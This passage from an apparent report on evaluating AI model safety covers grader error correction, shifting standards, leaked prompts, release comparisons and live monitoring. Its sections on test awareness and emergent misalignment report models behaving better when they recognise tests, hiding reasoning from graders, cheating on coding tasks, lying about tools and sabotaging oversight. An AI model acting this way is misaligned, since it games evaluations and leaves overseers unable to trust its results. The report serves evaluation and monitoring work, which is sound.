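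The correction needs the grader's error rates, which the developer can only estimate from answers that people have judged. In Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the variance of the corrected rate includes this uncertainty. Rewritten for failures instead of correct answers, their formula is

Var = [*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + *t*² × *se*(1 − *se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *t*)² × *sp*(1 − *sp*)/*m*₀] / (*se* + *sp* − 1)²

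Here *o* is the observed rate over *n* answers, and *t* is the corrected rate. The sensitivity *se* and specificity *sp* are estimated from *m*₁ failures and *m*₀ good answers that people have judged. When failures are rare, *t*² is tiny and (1 − *t*)² is almost 1, so an error in the specificity matters far more than one in the sensitivity.

If people have judged 1,000 answers to be good and the grader wrongly flagged 10 of them, uncertainty in the grader's specificity alone makes the corrected rate uncertain by about 0.7 percentage points either way. That is too imprecise to distinguish a rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.5 percent. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.1 points would take about 48,000 judged answers. Lee and colleagues show that about 200 can be enough for an interval 10 points wide, which may be adequate for an accuracy score but not for the rate of a rare failure.

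Having people read everything the grader flags takes much less work. In 10,000 conversations with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, this grader would flag about 109, of which 9 are real failures. Reading all 109 removes the false alarms, and dividing the remaining 9 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives 10, the true number of failures. The developer still has to estimate the sensitivity, but using 0.8 instead of 0.9 would raise the result only to about 11.

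### How reliable graders are

Some graders agree well with people. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator judged whether 185 responses gave useful help with something harmful, and their agreement was κ = 0.86.

Other graders would be unsafe to use without correction. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) tested a grader on 5,000 responses, of which people had judged 146 harmful. The grader caught 70 of these, missed 76, and flagged 233 harmless responses. Its flags would therefore give a failure rate of 6.1 percent, when the true rate was 2.9 percent. Its specificity was about 95 percent, but more than three-quarters of its flags were wrong. Of the 76 misses, 63 were harmful answers with an educational or explanatory framing.

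Published error rates need careful reading because they may be shares of all responses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports that its grader had a false positive rate of 3.7 percent and missed one violation in ten, but both figures are shares of all 270 responses. The study's other numbers imply that about 195 responses were violations and 75 were not, so the grader missed about 13 percent of the violations and wrongly flagged about 13 percent of the good answers. A developer who used 3.7 percent in the correction formula would get the wrong result.

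A grader that misses most defects can make a bad model look perfect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader for agents that handle customer transactions. That grader caught roughly a fifth of the known types of defect, and in one deployment it reported none. No formula can recover the true defect rate from such a result, so people have to read a sample of the conversations that passed.

Graders' errors also depend on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that graders are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Written instructions don't always help. In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), one grader gave empty affirmations an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, even though it was instructed to treat them as harmless. A specification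 should therefore state the grader's error rates for each behaviour.

### Comparing two models with an imperfect grader

If a grader makes the same errors on both models, its false alarms cancel in the comparison. But *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that the measured difference also shrinks, to the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1.

For the grader that missed 76 of 146 harmful responses, this factor is about 0.43. A candidate that is truly 2 points worse than the incumbent would appear only 0.86 points worse, and could pass a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin if the sample was large enough. The developer can fix this by multiplying the margin by the same factor, which reduces it from 1 point to 0.43 and requires many more prompts.

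The fix fails if the grader judges one model more accurately than the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two graders put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind because both were worse at judging its answers. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates put Gemma even further behind, by 33.0 and 21.8 points.

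Estimating the error rates separately for each model avoided the confident mistake, but with these poor graders the intervals ran from below −60 points to above +30. Another method, which adjusts each model's human-judged results using the grader's scores, got the direction right but made Gemma's lead about three times too large. Fiedler's example is extreme because one grader was barely better than chance on Gemma. But a candidate's style may differ from the incumbent's, so people should judge a sample of answers from both models before the developer trusts any correction.

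### Replacing the grader

Developers replace graders too, and a new grader can move the results by more than a typical margin. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the same 3,150 responses. GPT-4o rated 13 percent of them unsafe, and Haiku rated 15 percent unsafe. The paper reasonably calls the difference minor, but it would be enough to block a release if the margin were 1 point.

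Rewording the grading instructions can change results even more than replacing the grader. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve versions of its grading instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent, although the answers never changed. Much of this variation came from surface wording, such as whether the instructions called the grader a "senior AI safety evaluator" or a "seasoned content safety specialist".

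The effect varied between models, and GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points. The wording can therefore change which of two models looks safer. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under some instructions and a lower one under others. Copyright cases were by far the most sensitive, with a range of 39.6 points, and harassment cases did not move at all. Nobody judged the answers by hand, so we can't tell from the experiment which wording was right.

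Updating the grading model also shifts scores, in ways that are hard to predict. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models mark 2,377 school essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. The two versions in every pair differed in severity, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A provider withdrew access to one version halfway through the study.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that a newer version of a grader can be stricter or more lenient than the one before it. They had successive versions of several models score the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, by 0.45 standard deviations on a small set of test proposals, while a newer Qwen was more lenient than its predecessor. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93 percent of proposals the same score. It still wrote a different and relevant critique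 of each one, so a reader checking its explanations might not have noticed that the scores barely varied.

Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If the new grader is uniformly stricter or more lenient, the developer can adjust its scores. If it ranks answers differently, no adjustment can recover the old ranking, so the developer has to grade the old answers again. If it hardly distinguishes between answers any more, the developer should not use it. Zhang and Yang could usually tell which change had happened from about 200 gradings of 48 proposals. The graders in these studies scored essays and proposals, not ethical conduct, and Mistral's collapse did not carry over to code review, so the size of the shifts may not carry over either.

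### Re-measuring a reference model

A developer can detect such shifts by keeping a reference model, an old version whose weights never change, and retesting it each time. Suppose the reference model failed in 2.0 percent of conversations last year and fails in 3.1 percent on the same prompts now. Because its weights are fixed, if the rise is larger than chance would explain, something about the test has changed. A candidate that fails in 3.0 percent of conversations now may then be no worse than an incumbent that failed in 2.0 percent last year.

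Measuring the reference model in stages helps to locate the change.

| What the developer does | What a shift points to |
|---|---|
| Regrades the reference model's saved answers | The grader or its instructions |
| Has the reference model answer the old prompts again | The system prompt, tools or harness, if the saved answers still get the same grades |
| Has the reference model answer the new prompts | The difficulty of the new prompts |

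The first step resembles a bridging study and takes little effort because it requires no new answers. If people have also judged the saved answers, the developer can see whether the new grader is more accurate or just different. Sunkavalli found that regrading 20 essays was enough to catch four of the five version changes, though the smallest change would have needed about 100.

An ordinary significance test is a poor choice for developers who check continuously. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a common practice of rerunning such a test after every new observation, and the test raised a false alarm in 75 percent of cases where nothing had changed. Li's alternative regrades a fixed set of human-judged answers and analyses the results with a method designed for repeated checks. This works because a change in the product cannot affect saved answers. The method correctly identified the grader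 as the cause in all 60 runs where one version of Gemini silently replaced another.

A reference model shows only how the test grades an old model's answers, and Fiedler's results suggest that a grader may treat a new model's answers differently. Keeping the old grader doesn't avoid this problem. OpenAI's graders for deception often depend on a model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. An unchanged grader could therefore give stable results for years while missing more and more of the behaviour it was meant to detect.

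### How xAI changed its honesty test

Grok 4.1 scored 49 percent on MASK, just within xAI's old limit of 50 percent. The 0.67 percent that xAI reported for Grok 4.5 came from MASK-Rectified, which does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The two scores cannot be compared, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop came from better conduct rather than the new rule.

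The new rule makes sense in principle, because an actor reading a villain's lines is not lying, but someone has to decide which role-play is obvious. For example, a chatbot that gives customers a false answer while acting as a company's spokesman could be playing a part or deceiving them.

xAI could have made the change easy to interpret with a bridging study, scoring the same answers from Grok 4.1 under both rules. In an invented example, if 490 of 1,000 answers counted as lies under the old rule and 40 under the new one, the old limit of 50 percent would correspond to about 4 percent. This conversion would only hold for models that role-play about as often as Grok 4.1, so it should not become permanent. A developer could require the candidate to pass under both rules for one release, and then set a new limit based on harm.

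A smaller change in wording may have affected the self-harm test. The xAI card for Grok 4.6 says that a model fails if it doesn't recognise that a message implies self-harm or crisis, a rule the Grok 4.5 card doesn't mention. If xAI added the rule between the two cards without rescoring Grok 4.5, it could account for some of the rise from 0.50 to 0.84 percent.

The Grok 4.6 card also has a changelog, which is good practice. It lists the four results xAI corrected, including MASK and self-harm, but not the old figures or the reasons, so readers can't tell whether the corrections made the model look better or worse. A correction should give the old and new figures and state whether the new figures would have changed the release decision.

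### When the written standard changes

Some tests measure a model's conduct against a written specification, which its developer may revise. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values and retired much of the detailed style guidance, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A test based on a retired style rule would mark a model down for not doing something that OpenAI no longer asks for.

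Changes like this complicate any comparison over time. Guo and Wolfe found that compliance rates mostly rose from older models to newer ones, but noted that some increase was expected because the Spec had changed since the older models were trained. GPT-4o lost marks for not following rules that did not exist when OpenAI trained it. Guo and Wolfe say the results also reflect real improvement, which is plausible, but the published rates don't show how much of the increase comes from each. They also expect the test's prompts to change with the Spec.

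The remedy is again to grade the old and new models against both versions of the standard. In this invented example, the new standard is more lenient.

| Failure rate | Old standard | New standard |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 12% | 8% |
| Candidate | 15% | 11% |

The candidate is 3 points worse than the incumbent under either standard, but a developer who compared the incumbent's old result of 12 percent with the candidate's new result of 11 percent would see a small improvement.

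A candidate may score worse by the old standard and better by the new one because the developer trained it to follow the new one. The developer can then judge changed and unchanged clauses separately. The usual non-inferiority margin applies to unchanged clauses, but an absolute limit makes more sense for new or changed ones, because beating an incumbent that nobody trained to follow them proves little.

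This separation is difficult because OpenAI's grader receives the Model Spec along with each conversation, so rewriting one part could change how it grades the rest. Zhang's experiment shows how much a few words can matter. OpenAI has a good way to check for this. Guo and Wolfe describe writing hypothetical responses to each prompt, having people label them as compliant or not, and comparing the labels with the grader's verdicts. Where the two differ, staff work out whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong. A developer could repeat this check whenever it revises the standard, starting with the clauses it believes are unchanged.

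### Models that recognise a test

A language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a property called evaluation awareness. Drug regulation has no rule for this because a tablet cannot recognise an assay. Evaluation awareness is a problem even when the grader is perfect and the standard is fixed.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable OpenAI's tests are. They gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.38 percent of production conversations as tests, compared with 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py. Many of the production conversations mistaken for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

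That result shows that a model can recognise tests when asked, but it may not do so while taking them, so the researchers also examined the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote during the tests. The model explicitly reasoned that it was in an evaluation in 1.2 percent of samples from one group of alignment tests and 26.8 percent from another, compared with 0.018 percent of production conversations. It reasoned about how it was being overseen much more often, in 62 to 76 percent of samples from those tests and 0.12 percent of production conversations.

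In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) reported causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they are aware of being evaluated. Their training method greatly reduced covert actions, but they could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the reduction. Williams and colleagues found that awareness was more often judged to have influenced the model's decisions in alignment tests than in their simulations of real use. A developer cannot work out from either result how far to adjust a particular failure rate.

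Even a modest effect could mislead a comparison between versions. Suppose two models both fail in 0.1 percent of the conversations they recognise as tests and 2 percent of the rest. The incumbent recognises half of the test conversations, so it fails in 1.05 percent of them. The candidate recognises 99 percent, so it fails in about 0.12 percent. The candidate's failure rate on the test is almost nine times lower, but both models will fail in 2 percent of real conversations if neither mistakes real users for testers. Comparing against a reference model cannot reveal this, because the reference model's ability to recognise tests stays the same.

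Realistic prompts are the best remedy so far for models recognising tests. When OpenAI replayed real conversations to GPT-5.2, all three measures of test awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in production. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because a simulated tool can reveal the test. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A detector shown a real and a simulated session misidentified the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of these aids, the detector was wrong only 11.6 percent of the time.

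A developer still has to write the rarest and most dangerous requests itself, and these will probably contain clues that they are tests. A realistic replay can also be inaccurate for other reasons, as it was for calculator hacking. The detector was itself a language model, so a future candidate may detect clues that the detector missed.

A developer could also make test awareness part of the specification by running the detector on each test, checking the candidate's reasoning for mentions of testing, and not counting a pass if the rates were much higher than in real use. It could report failure rates separately for conversations with and without such mentions. Checking for mentions can expose a bad test but can't prove that a test is good, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

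### Leaked and reused prompts

A model may also score well because it has seen the prompts before. OpenAI open-sourced a first set of Model Spec prompts in 2025, which lets outsiders check its work but also means the prompts can end up in training data. This can happen by accident, because developers train on vast amounts of text from the web.

Newer models seem to recognise more old material. Zhang and Yang asked their graders to identify the research papers behind the proposals. Qwen 3.6 correctly named 29 percent and Qwen 3.5 named 12 percent. Hiding the titles cut Qwen 3.6's rate to 3 percent. Gemma 3 claimed to recognise 36 percent of the proposals but could not back this up, so asking a model whether it has seen something is not reliable.

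Sunkavalli gave models the first 150 words of published essays to see whether they would reproduce the rest, and found no sign of memorisation in any of 22 checks, even though one of the essay collections dates from 2012. A model could still have learned something from a text it can't recite, so passing this check is weak evidence that a test was not in its training data.

Fresh prompts provide a better check. Suppose a candidate fails on 1 percent of old prompts and 4 percent of new ones. The new prompts may be harder, so the developer also runs a reference model trained before the old prompts existed. If that model fails on 5 percent of the old prompts and 6 percent of the new ones, the new set is about 1 point harder, and the remaining 2 points of the candidate's gap suggest that the old prompts have leaked. The estimate is rough, because a set that is 1 point harder for one model may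 be 2 points harder for another.

Reusing a test can make it less informative even if the prompts stay secret, because each time a developer adjusts a model after seeing its results, the developer learns a little about what scores well. It is unclear how fast this happens. Zhang and Yang revised proposals for six rounds to raise their scores from one grader and detected no moderate or large gain specific to that grader. But six rounds of editing text is a much weaker form of optimization than months of training against the same test.

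The safest rule is to seal a set of prompts, use it for one release decision and then move it to the development set. Some reuse is possible in theory. For example, a developer could test up to five candidates in turn, learn only whether each passed overall and release the first that does. Testing each at the 1 percent level would keep the total risk of releasing a bad one below 5 percent, even if the developer retrains after each failure. But if the developer also learns which of 32 slices failed, each test has more than 4 billion possible reports, and the 1 percent level no longer guarantees that limit. In practice, even the limited version rarely helps, because investigating a failure properly requires reading the transcripts, which reveals the sealed prompts.

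Sealed prompts therefore take a lot of work to write. A developer that needs 3,000 prompts for one critical behaviour and tests five candidates a year would have to write 15,000 for that behaviour alone. If the grader is another company's model, sending it the conversations also reveals the prompts to that company, so the developer should grade its most sensitive sets with a model it runs itself.

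## When the model or its use changes: unstable training and monitoring after release

A drug maker can release millions of tablets after testing a few dozen because it knows its manufacturing process well. An AI developer knows much less about how its next training run will turn out. The model's behaviour can also change after release, even if its weights stay the same.

### Why a good record earns lighter testing

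Before selling a drug, a manufacturer has to show that its manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) divides this work into three stages. The manufacturer designs the process, checks that it works reproducibly at commercial scale, and then keeps checking during routine production that it stays under control.

Some inspection rules allow lighter inspection after a good record. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) has three levels of inspection and rules for switching between them. An earlier edition became the civilian standard ANSI Z1.4, according to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* gives the same rules for both standards.

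| Switch | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two batches fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | Ten batches in a row pass with few defects in total, and production is steady |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails, or production becomes irregular |

Ten good releases may not justify lighter testing for an AI developer, as a run of good batches can for a manufacturer. The military standard is meant for batches "produced in a stable environment", and ASQ, the American quality society, describes Z1.4 as a system for "a continuing stream of lots". A new model version usually has new training data and reward signals, and sometimes new methods, as if a factory changed the recipe for every batch.

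Ten passes without a failure would be weak evidence even if the training process were stable. By the success run theorem, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that at least 74 percent of versions pass.

The military standard has separate advice for an isolated batch, which is closer to a model version. It advises the inspector to pick a plan that keeps the consumer's risk low at a stated unacceptable failure rate, with no credit for past batches. The standard's plans don't cover acceptable failure rates below 0.01 percent, so they would be too loose for critical failures.

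Tightened inspection does carry over to AI models. If two of a developer's last five candidates failed, it could test with twice the usual sample size until five candidates in a row pass. This rule does not depend on the process being stable, and it mainly adds computing time.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model did so 20 percent of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected for showing interesting behaviour, and 6 percent of the time, a fairer estimate, on 48 questions the team had registered in advance.

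Training on incorrect advice can produce the same misalignment as training on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed this with advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and subtle errors are harder to find in training data.

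The effect also appears in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues produced it by rewarding wrong answers, but when they trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight without becoming broadly malicious. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) did find a general rise in misalignment after models learned to cheat in a simple training environment, and a smaller rise when the environment was harder to cheat.

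Repeating the same training does not always give the same result. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code twice each, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training. Two models became misaligned both times and three only once, which is too inconsistent to pass validation for a drug manufacturing process.

The length of training also mattered. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, with no detectable misalignment. After that, its behaviour got sharply worse. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned. Two checkpoints from the same run can therefore perform almost equally well on the task but behave very differently.

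A single overall score can miss such changes. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours before and after. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible worsening, so a rise in the failure rate from 10 to 55 percent, which is 45 of a possible 90 points, scores 0.5.

| Model | Average over eight behaviours | Deception |
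|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Gemma-4-31B's average score looks safe, but its deception score does not. The researchers also scored each fine-tuned model on the eight original questions. Among pairs of models with identical scores on those questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours. This is another reason to rerun the whole specification after even a narrow change and to check each behaviour separately.

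The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. This might be a sign of progress, although Qwen3.8-27B's result may not predict how it would respond to full training, because the model has an unusual design and the fine-tuning method left much of it untouched. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability, since its scores on ordinary capability tests fell by almost 7 points.

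It is unclear which models are most vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and the largest change they found was in a model with 14 billion parameters. The two studies used different training data and tests, and Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once.

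Even good data may cause some misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. Wang and colleagues saw this with human-written data only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent.

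Most of these experiments used high concentrations of deliberately bad data, so their rates don't predict what would happen in an ordinary update. The damage can also be easy to repair. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, 200 good examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But a developer can't assume that a narrow change in training will have only narrow effects, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that ordinary commercial training can go wrong too.

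### Comparing a product before and after a change

Drug regulation has a better model for this than routine batch testing. Makers of biological medicines, such as antibodies, often change their production process, and even slight changes can affect the product. The European Medicines Agency's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products* (2005), an international guideline known as ICH Q5E, explains how to compare the product made before a change with that made after it.

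The two products must be "highly similar", though not necessarily identical, and the maker must know enough about the drug to be confident that any remaining difference will not harm patients. Passing the usual release specification is generally not enough, because its tests are meant to confirm routine quality and leave much of the product undescribed.

Several steps in the guideline have a fairly direct equivalent for models.

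| What the drug maker does | What a model developer could do |
|---|---|
| Considers every foreseeable effect of the change | Before training, list the behaviours that a new reward might worsen |
| Adds tests for effects that the old tests would miss | Write a test for false reports before rewarding the model for finishing tasks |
| Measures the same property by different methods | Test honesty with set questions, simulated work and human testers |
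| Looks into results that pass but break with past trends | Investigate a failure rate that has tripled, even if it is within its limit |
| Checks for drift over a series of changes | Compare the candidate with all earlier releases |

Lying about tools more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, an example of a broken trend. At about 0.2 percent of replies, it would have stayed under an absolute limit of 0.5 percent, but a rule like the one in the guideline would have required OpenAI to find out why it rose.

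If laboratory tests cannot show whether a difference matters, the drug maker may have to run animal or clinical studies. Similarly, an AI developer could release the candidate to a small share of users and grade a sample of its replies, once it has ruled out critical failures. The guideline also discourages widening an acceptance limit after a process change without a justification. The same advice applies to developers whose new model has just missed a limit.

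The comparison works best for small updates, such as one new reward on the same base model. The guideline does not cover products that turn out not to be highly similar, and many new models would fall into that group because their developers meant them to be different. A new base model is more like a new drug, so its developer should look for new kinds of failure as well as measure the known ones.

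Drug makers can also often say, from years of laboratory and clinical work, which chemical properties of a drug affect patients. Nobody can yet say with similar confidence which changes to a model's training will affect its honesty.

### Changes in behaviour with the same weights

A model's failure rates vary after release, even though its weights do not degrade. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in real ChatGPT use. For the median behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between models. For the behaviours with the largest changes (above the 75th percentile), switching models made more difference.

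Besides users, OpenAI's changes to system prompts and other adjustments while the models were in service could also have caused some of the variation. Some of it must also be chance. The sample for GPT-5.2 had about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. GPT-5.2 failed on self-harm in about 5 of every 100,000 replies. If the researchers graded one reply per conversation, a typical week would contain only one or two such failures, and a count that small can easily double or halve by chance.

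The finding is still a good reason to compare two models during the same weeks. If a developer compares the incumbent's failure rate in December with the candidate's in March, a difference may come from the users, the system prompt or chance.

A fault outside the weights can also cause sudden and serious failures that a test of the weights alone would miss. In July 2025, xAI's Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the model received a post, and said the underlying model was not the cause. For 16 hours, the update restored old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering, so users' extremist posts influenced its replies.

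In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three infrastructure bugs that had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, and in the worst hour it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported. The bugs did not affect the ethics of the answers, but a similar fault could cut off a safety instruction.

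### Defining the release and giving it an expiry date

The specification should therefore define a release as the weights, the system prompt, the tools, any filters and the serving settings. Serving settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the software and hardware that run the model. Changing any of these makes a new release, though not every change needs the same tests.

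| Change | Test before it goes live |
|---|---|
| New weights | The whole specification, with a search for new kinds of failure |
| New system prompt, tool or filter | The whole specification, on the same weights |
| New serving software or hardware | A fixed set of prompts on the old and new systems, then the critical behaviours |

Every change to the system prompt warrants a full run, because even a small change can have a large effect. A few added sentences more than halved Grok 4 Fast's dishonesty rate when it reasoned before answering, and a badly chosen sentence could presumably do as much damage. The rule needs an exception for emergency changes such as OpenAI's quick fix to GPT-4o's system prompt. In those cases, the developer could make the change at once and run the tests within a day or two.

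Release results should also expire. FDA warns that a drug batch slightly low on active ingredient may pass its release test but fall below the limit before its expiry date. ICH Q5E adds that storage tests can reveal faults that the first tests missed, such as a trace of an enzyme that slowly breaks down the drug. Similarly, a chatbot might grow more flattering as it builds up memories of a user over several weeks, and a test made of short, separate conversations would not detect the change.

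A developer could treat a release result as valid for three months, or until use changes by an amount fixed in advance. In the earlier self-harm example, the formula for deriving a margin from harm gave 0.1 percentage points. If conversations about self-harm become twice as common, the margin falls to 0.05 points. A model that passed before might now fail, even though the model itself has not changed.

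When the result expires, the developer reruns the tests in the specification on prompts from recent use. Drug makers can learn how a product ages before its expiry date by storing it under harsher conditions, which speeds up its breakdown. A developer could similarly test a model early on the use it expects next year, with more long tasks, for example, or a larger share of users in a new country.

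### Counting failures from day to day

Between these tests, the developer can grade a random sample of live replies every day. Suppose it checks 20,000 replies a day for encouraging emotional reliance. At the rate OpenAI's simulation predicted for GPT-5.4, this sample would contain about two such failures a day. The developer wants to know soon if the rate doubles to four a day, but a day with four failures is not unusual when the average is two.

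A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, solves this by adding up small excesses over several days:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *x* − *k*)

Here *x* is the number of failures that day, and *k* is an allowance between the acceptable and unacceptable averages. If those averages are 2 and 4, *k* can be 3. *S* then rises after a day with more than 3 failures and falls after a day with fewer. It never goes below zero, so a long run of good days cannot hide a later problem. The developer investigates when *S* reaches an alarm limit, which is 8 in this example.

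In this invented example, the model's behaviour gets worse after day 4.

| Day | Failures (*x*) | Calculation | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 3, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 3, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 + 6 − 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 + 4 − 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 + 5 − 3 | 8 (alarm) |

None of these days is extreme on its own. A model with an average of two failures a day will have a day with six or more about once every two months. Four bad days in a row are much stronger evidence, but a rule applied to each day separately does not account for the streak.

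The next table compares the CUSUM with rules that raise an alarm after a single bad day, assuming that failures are independent and occur at a constant average rate.

| Rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more failures in a day | 60 days | 5 days |
| Seven or more in a day | 221 days | 9 days |
| Eight or more in a day | 912 days | 20 days |
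| CUSUM with *k* = 3 and a limit of 8 | About 1,900 days | 8 days |

The CUSUM detects a doubling slightly sooner than the rule of seven and raises about a ninth as many false alarms. The lower false-alarm rate matters when a developer tracks many behaviours. With 20 behaviours, as in OpenAI's study, the CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every three months. The rule of six would raise one every three days, and staff would soon stop taking its alarms seriously.

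The CUSUM detects larger changes faster. At the rate OpenAI observed for GPT-5.4, this sample would contain about 6.4 failures a day, and the CUSUM would raise an alarm after about three days on average.

Real traffic is less regular than this. Students go on holiday, news stories change what people ask about, and failures come in clusters, all of which cause more false alarms. The developer should test the allowance and the limit on several months of old traffic before relying on them. As in release testing, people need to read the flagged replies before anyone counts them.

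### Checking every day without raising false alarms

Developers often run an ordinary significance test instead, which has a 5 percent false alarm rate if they run it once. If they run it on each day's new data for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent. Retesting the running total after every observation also raises the chance of a false alarm, as Li's simulation showed.

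A sequential test avoids this by keeping a score that works like a gambler's money. The score starts at 1, and each day the developer multiplies it by

2ˣ × *e*⁻²

This multiplier is the probability of *x* failures in a day if the average is four, divided by the probability if the average is two. A day with many failures raises the score and a day with few lowers it. If the true average is two, the multiplier averages 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20. Likewise, the score of a model that has not got worse has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer looks and whenever it stops.

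In the example, the score is 0.34 after day 4, 12.9 after day 6 and 27.9 after day 7, when the developer can conclude that the average is above two.

This test's weakness is that it never resets. After a month of two failures a day, the score would be about one hundred-millionth, and it would then need roughly four weeks of four failures a day to reach 20. The test therefore works best for questions with a known starting date, such as whether a new version is worse than its limit in its first two weeks. The CUSUM is better for a change that could come at any time. The two methods use nearly the same arithmetic, because the logarithm of this test's daily multiplier is 0.69 × (*x* − 2.89), and rounding 2.89 gives the CUSUM's allowance of 3.

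### Rolling back a model and reporting the failure

When a live model fails, a developer that runs it on its own servers can restore the previous version. In April 2025 this took OpenAI about 24 hours. A drug maker issuing a recall has to get boxes back from pharmacies and people's homes, and it never recovers all of them.

A regression that reaches users keeps causing harm until the developer notices it and rolls it back. If a product gives 100 million replies a day and the failure rate doubles from 10 to 20 per 100,000, there are 10,000 extra failures a day. If the developer takes eight days to notice and one to roll back, there would be 90,000 extra failures in total. Grading 200,000 replies a day instead of 20,000 would usually reveal the doubling within a day or two, so the developer should consider the expected harm when choosing how many replies to grade.

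Rollback only works if the developer has kept the old version ready to run, including its system prompt and settings. Even then, it may not help. If failures rose because a new group of users arrived, the old version may do no better with them. The developer can check this before switching back by running both versions on the same recent prompts.

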